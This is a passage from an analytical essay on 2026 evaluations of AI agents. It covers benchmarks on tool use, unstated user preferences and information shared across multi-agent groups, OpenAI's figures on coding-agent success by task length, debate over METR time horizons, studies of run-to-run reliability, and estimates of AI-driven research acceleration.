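The most striking result comes from an online shop that the agent runs for 365 simulated days. This took the trained model between 1,147 and 1,825 turns, compared with an average of about 60 in the generated environments. It also ended with more money than Qwen3.7-Max, which averaged 165,224. But each average comes from only five runs, and one of the untrained model's runs ended in bankruptcy. Several of the same researchers also built the shop benchmark, and running a shop is much like the inventory problems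 in the training. The gain on general tool use, which is less like the training, was under three points.

### The right tools, then the right path

Researchers can supply more than missing numbers. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulates an organisation whose departments keep adding, replacing and retiring software tools. The catalogue holds about 800 to 890 tools at a time, some with overlapping functions or poor descriptions. A simulated user makes a request and gives further details only when the agent asks. A run succeeds if the agent makes all the required changes to a database. The best system, GPT-5.5 in Codex, succeeded on 42.3% of tasks. Its searches found 90% of the tools it needed, but four out of five tools they returned were irrelevant.

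To find the cause, Qiao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 more and more help:

1. The agent searches the whole catalogue.
2. It searches only the tools for the task's own field.
3. It receives every tool that the task uses in any version of the catalogue, including tools that no longer work.
4. It receives only the relevant tools that work now.
5. It also receives the order in which to use them.

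Success rose at each step up to the fourth but not at the fifth. Qiao and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is mainly in using the tools correctly, not in planning.

The order in which the researchers supplied information biases the result towards this conclusion. A path lists the tools, so if the researchers had supplied it first, its measured effect would have included the effect of supplying the tools. The tasks also need only about five tool calls on average, so once an agent has just the tools it needs, their order may be fairly obvious. No condition supplied the details that the user was holding back, so some of the remaining failures may come from questions the agent never asked rather than from misuse of the tools.

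### Preferences that nobody mentions

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, measured how much worse an agent can do when it leaves questions unasked. They created 20 simulated users with 284 standing rules between them, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The agent first helps a user with everyday tasks and can ask questions as it goes. Later the user is offline, and the agent has to make decisions such as whether to accept an invitation. Each of these decisions depends on one rule, which the user never volunteers.

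The table shows the share of later decisions that three of the eight models got right.

| Model | No advice | Told it may ask about rules | Told to ask once per session | Given the relevant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 96.7% |

Giving the eight models the rule raised their success rates by 62 to 77 percentage points. Advising them to ask recovered at most 15.5% of that gain, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Wu and colleagues told the models to ask one question about a rule in every session, seven of them did, but only 6 to 10% of their questions matched one of the user's rules. These seven failed mostly because they asked the wrong questions rather than because they forgot the answers, since they correctly applied 70 to 87% of the rules they did learn in cases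 where the earlier tasks had involved the same kind of action.

An agent with perfect judgement would also fall short of the last column, because it can't know which of a person's many preferences will matter later, and the earlier tasks don't require any of them. The simulated user may also be less forthcoming than a real one. It replies that it has no strong preference when a question matches no rule, and it reveals only one rule when a question does match. A broad question, such as "Is there anything I should always avoid?", might prompt a real person to list several things. Still, there were two earlier sessions for every rule, so one well-chosen question per session would have been more than enough to uncover them all.

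### Facts split among several agents

Sometimes other agents hold the missing facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts a classic social psychology experiment into a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready; that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter; and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right choice is to drive to North Hill, which looks worst on the shared facts alone.

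Across 65 tasks and 15 models, mostly from 2025, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. To find out where the discussions went wrong, Li and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on three tasks under different conditions.

| Condition | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| Agents know that their information may differ | 36.7% |
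| Agents have instructions to share all their information | 46.7% |
| Every agent must disclose all its facts before the discussion | 96.7% |
| One agent has all the facts, with no discussion | 73.3% |

The agents could combine the facts once all of them had been shared, but they often didn't share them. Even when told directly to share, they were wrong more than half the time. The standard prompt asked for messages one or two sentences long, which may have discouraged sharing, although each agent in the village task had just one private fact to report. People have similar trouble. On the same three tasks, they chose correctly 60.4% of the time when they had all the facts and 38.5% of the time after a discussion in which each person started with only some of them.

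### Why the tests point to different causes

Missing facts look decisive in the last two experiments and almost unimportant in Shen and colleagues' results, partly because of how the researchers selected their tasks. Wu and colleagues kept a decision only if a model usually got it right with the rule and wrong without it. Li and colleagues applied a similar filter to 57 of their 65 tasks. These filters would have removed tasks that needed difficult planning, because supplying the facts would not have been enough to solve them. Missing facts were therefore almost the only possible cause of failure in the tasks that remained. Shen and colleagues' problems still require the agent to plan across many periods after it has every number.

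It also matters whether the agent can tell that something is missing. The hardware store's instructions state that true demand is hidden and that a query will reveal it. Wu and colleagues' agents had no sign that a particular preference existed. ERP-Bench is between the two, since its company policies are in notes that an agent can open if it thinks to look. Supplying a fact at the right moment also means that the agent does not have to recognise the fact's importance. Many agents failed at that step when they came across planted solutions and did not use them.

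Researchers could compare the causes more fairly by supplying several kinds of help, separately and together, on the same tasks. Rakhsha and colleagues did this in their games, mainly with small Qwen3 models. Hints about the next step consistently helped, while the value of a state summary or a shorter history depended on the game and the model. Qiao and colleagues found instead that supplying the right path added nothing in Δτ-Bench, perhaps because the tasks differ. An agent in the games chooses among very few kinds of action but may need a long series of them, while one in Δτ-Bench needs about five calls and has to pick the tools from a catalogue of hundreds.

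## Success rates in real work

A person who gives an agent real work can supply a missing fact or correct a bad plan when the agent gets stuck. A success rate therefore means little unless it separates what the agent did alone from what it did with help. OpenAI makes this distinction in its figures for its own researchers, who use coding agents throughout the day.

### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

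In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether coding agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them. It grouped the tasks by how long it estimated they would take a person. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and its chart of success over time omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The report uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

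Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could raise or lower the success rate. If 30 of 100 tasks have no clear outcome and agents succeed on 32 of the other 70, the reported rate is 46%. The rate across all 100 tasks would be 32% if the uncertain ones all failed and 62% if they all succeeded. The exclusion probably also removes much of the work whose quality is hard to judge, which is where METR found models weakest.

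The second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, came out in November and compares March with October using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the results. In October, agents completed without human intervention 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

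Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers. The other 75% may include tasks that agents finished with help, although *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes them as failures.

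OpenAI found in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Some of these interventions were presumably not rescues. A researcher may step in after changing their mind or seeing a quicker way, and the agent then loses the chance to succeed alone, whereas nobody interrupts an agent in METR's tests.

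OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is about work under human direction, so it is consistent with a 35% success rate for agents working alone on much shorter tasks.

### Why success falls so slowly with length

If the hazard rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. The 46% success rate in the two-to-four-hour band would then fall to about 21% in the four-to-eight-hour band, but OpenAI found 35%. For March, the predicted rate is 5% and the observed rate was 13%. In METR's data, success also falls more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts, but there are more possible reasons for this in real work.

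Difficulty varies within each band. Suppose the shorter band contained only two kinds of task, one with monitoring's success rate (79%) and one with inference code's (25%). The easier kind would have to make up about 39% of the tasks to give 46% overall. If each kind had its own constant hazard rate, doubling the length would reduce 79% to 62% and 25% to 6%, for an overall rate of 28%. This is halfway between the 21% predicted by a single constant hazard rate and the observed 35%. Monitoring may also weaken the link between length and difficulty, because a training run can take hours even when nothing goes wrong.

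Researchers also choose what to delegate. They might hand over a three-hour task without much thought, but give an agent a whole day's work only when the instructions are clear and the result is easy to check. The longer tasks in the data would then be unusually easy for their length.

Errors in the estimated times make the two bands look more alike than they are. Each band covers only a factor of two, while METR estimates that its experts misjudge a fifth of task times by more than a factor of four. If OpenAI's estimates are similarly rough, many tasks are in the wrong band. If a quarter of the tasks in each band belonged in the other, the true success rates would be 51.5% and 29.5%, rather than the measured 46% and 35%. A constant hazard rate would then predict 26.5% for the longer band, so errors of this size alone would remove most of the discrepancy.

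The rise since March is hard to interpret for similar reasons. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, and its September report shows notable growth in monitoring, which agents do well. If monitoring and inference code were the only kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 10% to 30% of tasks, overall success would rise from 30% to 41% even if the agents didn't improve. But researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer work, which may have made the tasks in each band harder. The doubling of the success rate could therefore overstate or understate how much the agents improved.

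### Twelve minutes or many hours

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's figures, and similar ones from Google, contradict influential forecasts based on METR's time horizons. Some of these forecasts convert a model's score on ECI, an index that combines results from many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon. Another comes from AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes people. The table shows how many times longer each forecast's 80% horizon is than the 80% horizon in the company's internal data.

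| Estimate of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| From ECI, for the company's own model | 33 times | 41 times |
| From ECI, for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

The estimate for the best models is 26.7 hours, so Naam's ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

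Naam attributes the gap to how researchers build benchmarks. A program must be able to score the results, so benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messier work people do in their jobs. Naam credits METR with recognising this problem and working on it. His explanation fits the finding of Kwa and colleagues that agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length.

OpenAI's two bands provide a rough check on the 12-minute figure. The table below assumes that typical tasks in the bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draws METR's logistic curve and the Weibull curve through each month's success rates.

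| Curve | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Weibull | 35 minutes | 2 hours 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

Naam's figure of 12 minutes is between the two October estimates, which are uncertain because tasks that short are far outside both bands. The 50% horizon is more certain, since agents already succeeded on 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. At about 2.2 hours, it is a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR reports for the best public models. The gap is wider at 80% because success in OpenAI's data depends only weakly on task length, so a task has to be very short before agents succeed 80% of the time.

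Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The two bands are not enough to confirm this. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon would grow by a factor of 3.9 from March to October. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 on the logistic curve and 3.8 on the Weibull, while its 80% horizon grew by a factor of 1.3 on the logistic and 3 on the Weibull. On the Weibull curve, agents therefore improved at real work nearly as fast as on METR's tasks, but on the logistic curve they improved much more slowly.

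### The objections to Naam's comparison

One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that ECI might not be the ideal measure, which seems right for the largest ratios. On the logistic curve with β = 1, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 107 hours, four times the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November for the best public models. A 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of between 4 and 9 hours, depending on the curve. That is still about 20 to 43 times as long as OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a gap remains without ECI.

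Critics also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could affect the comparison with the best models, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's internal results with the estimate for its own model. Naam objects that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and wants AI companies to compete in publishing such figures.

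The remaining objection is that some tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to change a system it has no permission to change. If slightly more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on less than 80% of them, so its 80% horizon would be zero.

The effect of impossible tasks depends on how common they are. If a fifth of the tasks in each of OpenAI's bands were impossible, excluding them would raise the October 80% horizon on the logistic curve from 16 minutes to 44. If two fifths were impossible, excluding them would raise it to 2.4 hours. A share that high is unlikely to hold for every kind of work, since agents succeeded alone on 79% of monitoring tasks. Impossible tasks could account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

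METR's and OpenAI's horizons may also differ because they are based on how long different people take. METR times newcomers to the job, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff in one comparison. OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time one of its own researchers would need. If so, OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours would correspond to between 11 and 40 hours for a newcomer, which includes METR's figure of 27 hours. But OpenAI describes the estimate only as the time a human would take, which could mean a newcomer or one of its researchers.

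Even if this explained the whole gap, Naam would be right about what the gap means for employers. A company deciding which work to give an agent needs to know how much of its own staff's time the agent can replace. For OpenAI's researchers in October, an agent working alone had roughly an even chance of finishing a task that would take a person a little over two hours. METR's 27-hour figure would have been a poor guide to that. It may still be a good measure of what agents can do when the instructions are complete and a program can check the result.

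### The same task on another day

OpenAI's rates don't show whether an agent that succeeds at a task once would succeed at it again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running 15 models five times on every task. The models ranged from early 2024's GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service requests from the benchmark τ-bench. The paper left out the other 24 airline requests because other researchers had found errors in them.

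If p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t, and there are T tasks, the outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) · Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

A task contributes 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if exactly half the runs succeed. With only five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on each run would score about 0.2 on average, because its runs sometimes agree by luck.

Consistency was low for all the models, which often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. Rabanser and colleagues had turned off random word choice wherever a model allowed it, but tiny differences in the computation remained, such as rounding that depends on how busy the server is. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

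The measure also reflects ability, because an agent that always fails gets the maximum score. Over many runs, an agent with a 10% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, the same as one with a 90% chance, while an agent with a 50% chance scores 0. A model that improves from 10% to 50% therefore becomes less consistent by this measure. This may partly explain why smaller models often scored as well as or better than larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their runs vary more.

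Repeated runs use the same instructions each time, but people at work word the same request in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and found that many models' results changed with the wording. Most models were less affected by deliberate faults, such as failed tool calls, and by changes to the names and formats in their tools.

They also asked each agent how confident it was after it finished. Recent models had become better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. To know which results to trust, a user also needs the agent to be more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks and always states 46% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user still has to check every result. Newer models had generally become better at distinguishing their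 successes from their failures on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent ones had become worse.

Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness to such changes and the quality of the confidence ratings into one reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, the score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Both benchmarks are narrow, and the study ran each with a single harness. The newest models tested date from mid-2026, so the results don't rule out larger gains since then.

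As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if someone checks its work, but can be unacceptable if nobody does.

### What uneven agents are worth under human direction

OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents valuable even though the agents often need help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that in October agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This answer reflects how useful researchers think agents are, which may differ from how much agents speed up their work.

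The researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. High-level planning made up very little of the text agents produced, according to OpenAI's September report. So the success rates come mostly from work where someone had already chosen the question, and they leave out much of the exploration that research requires.

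Agents directed in this way may already be speeding up research considerably, despite their uneven performance. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
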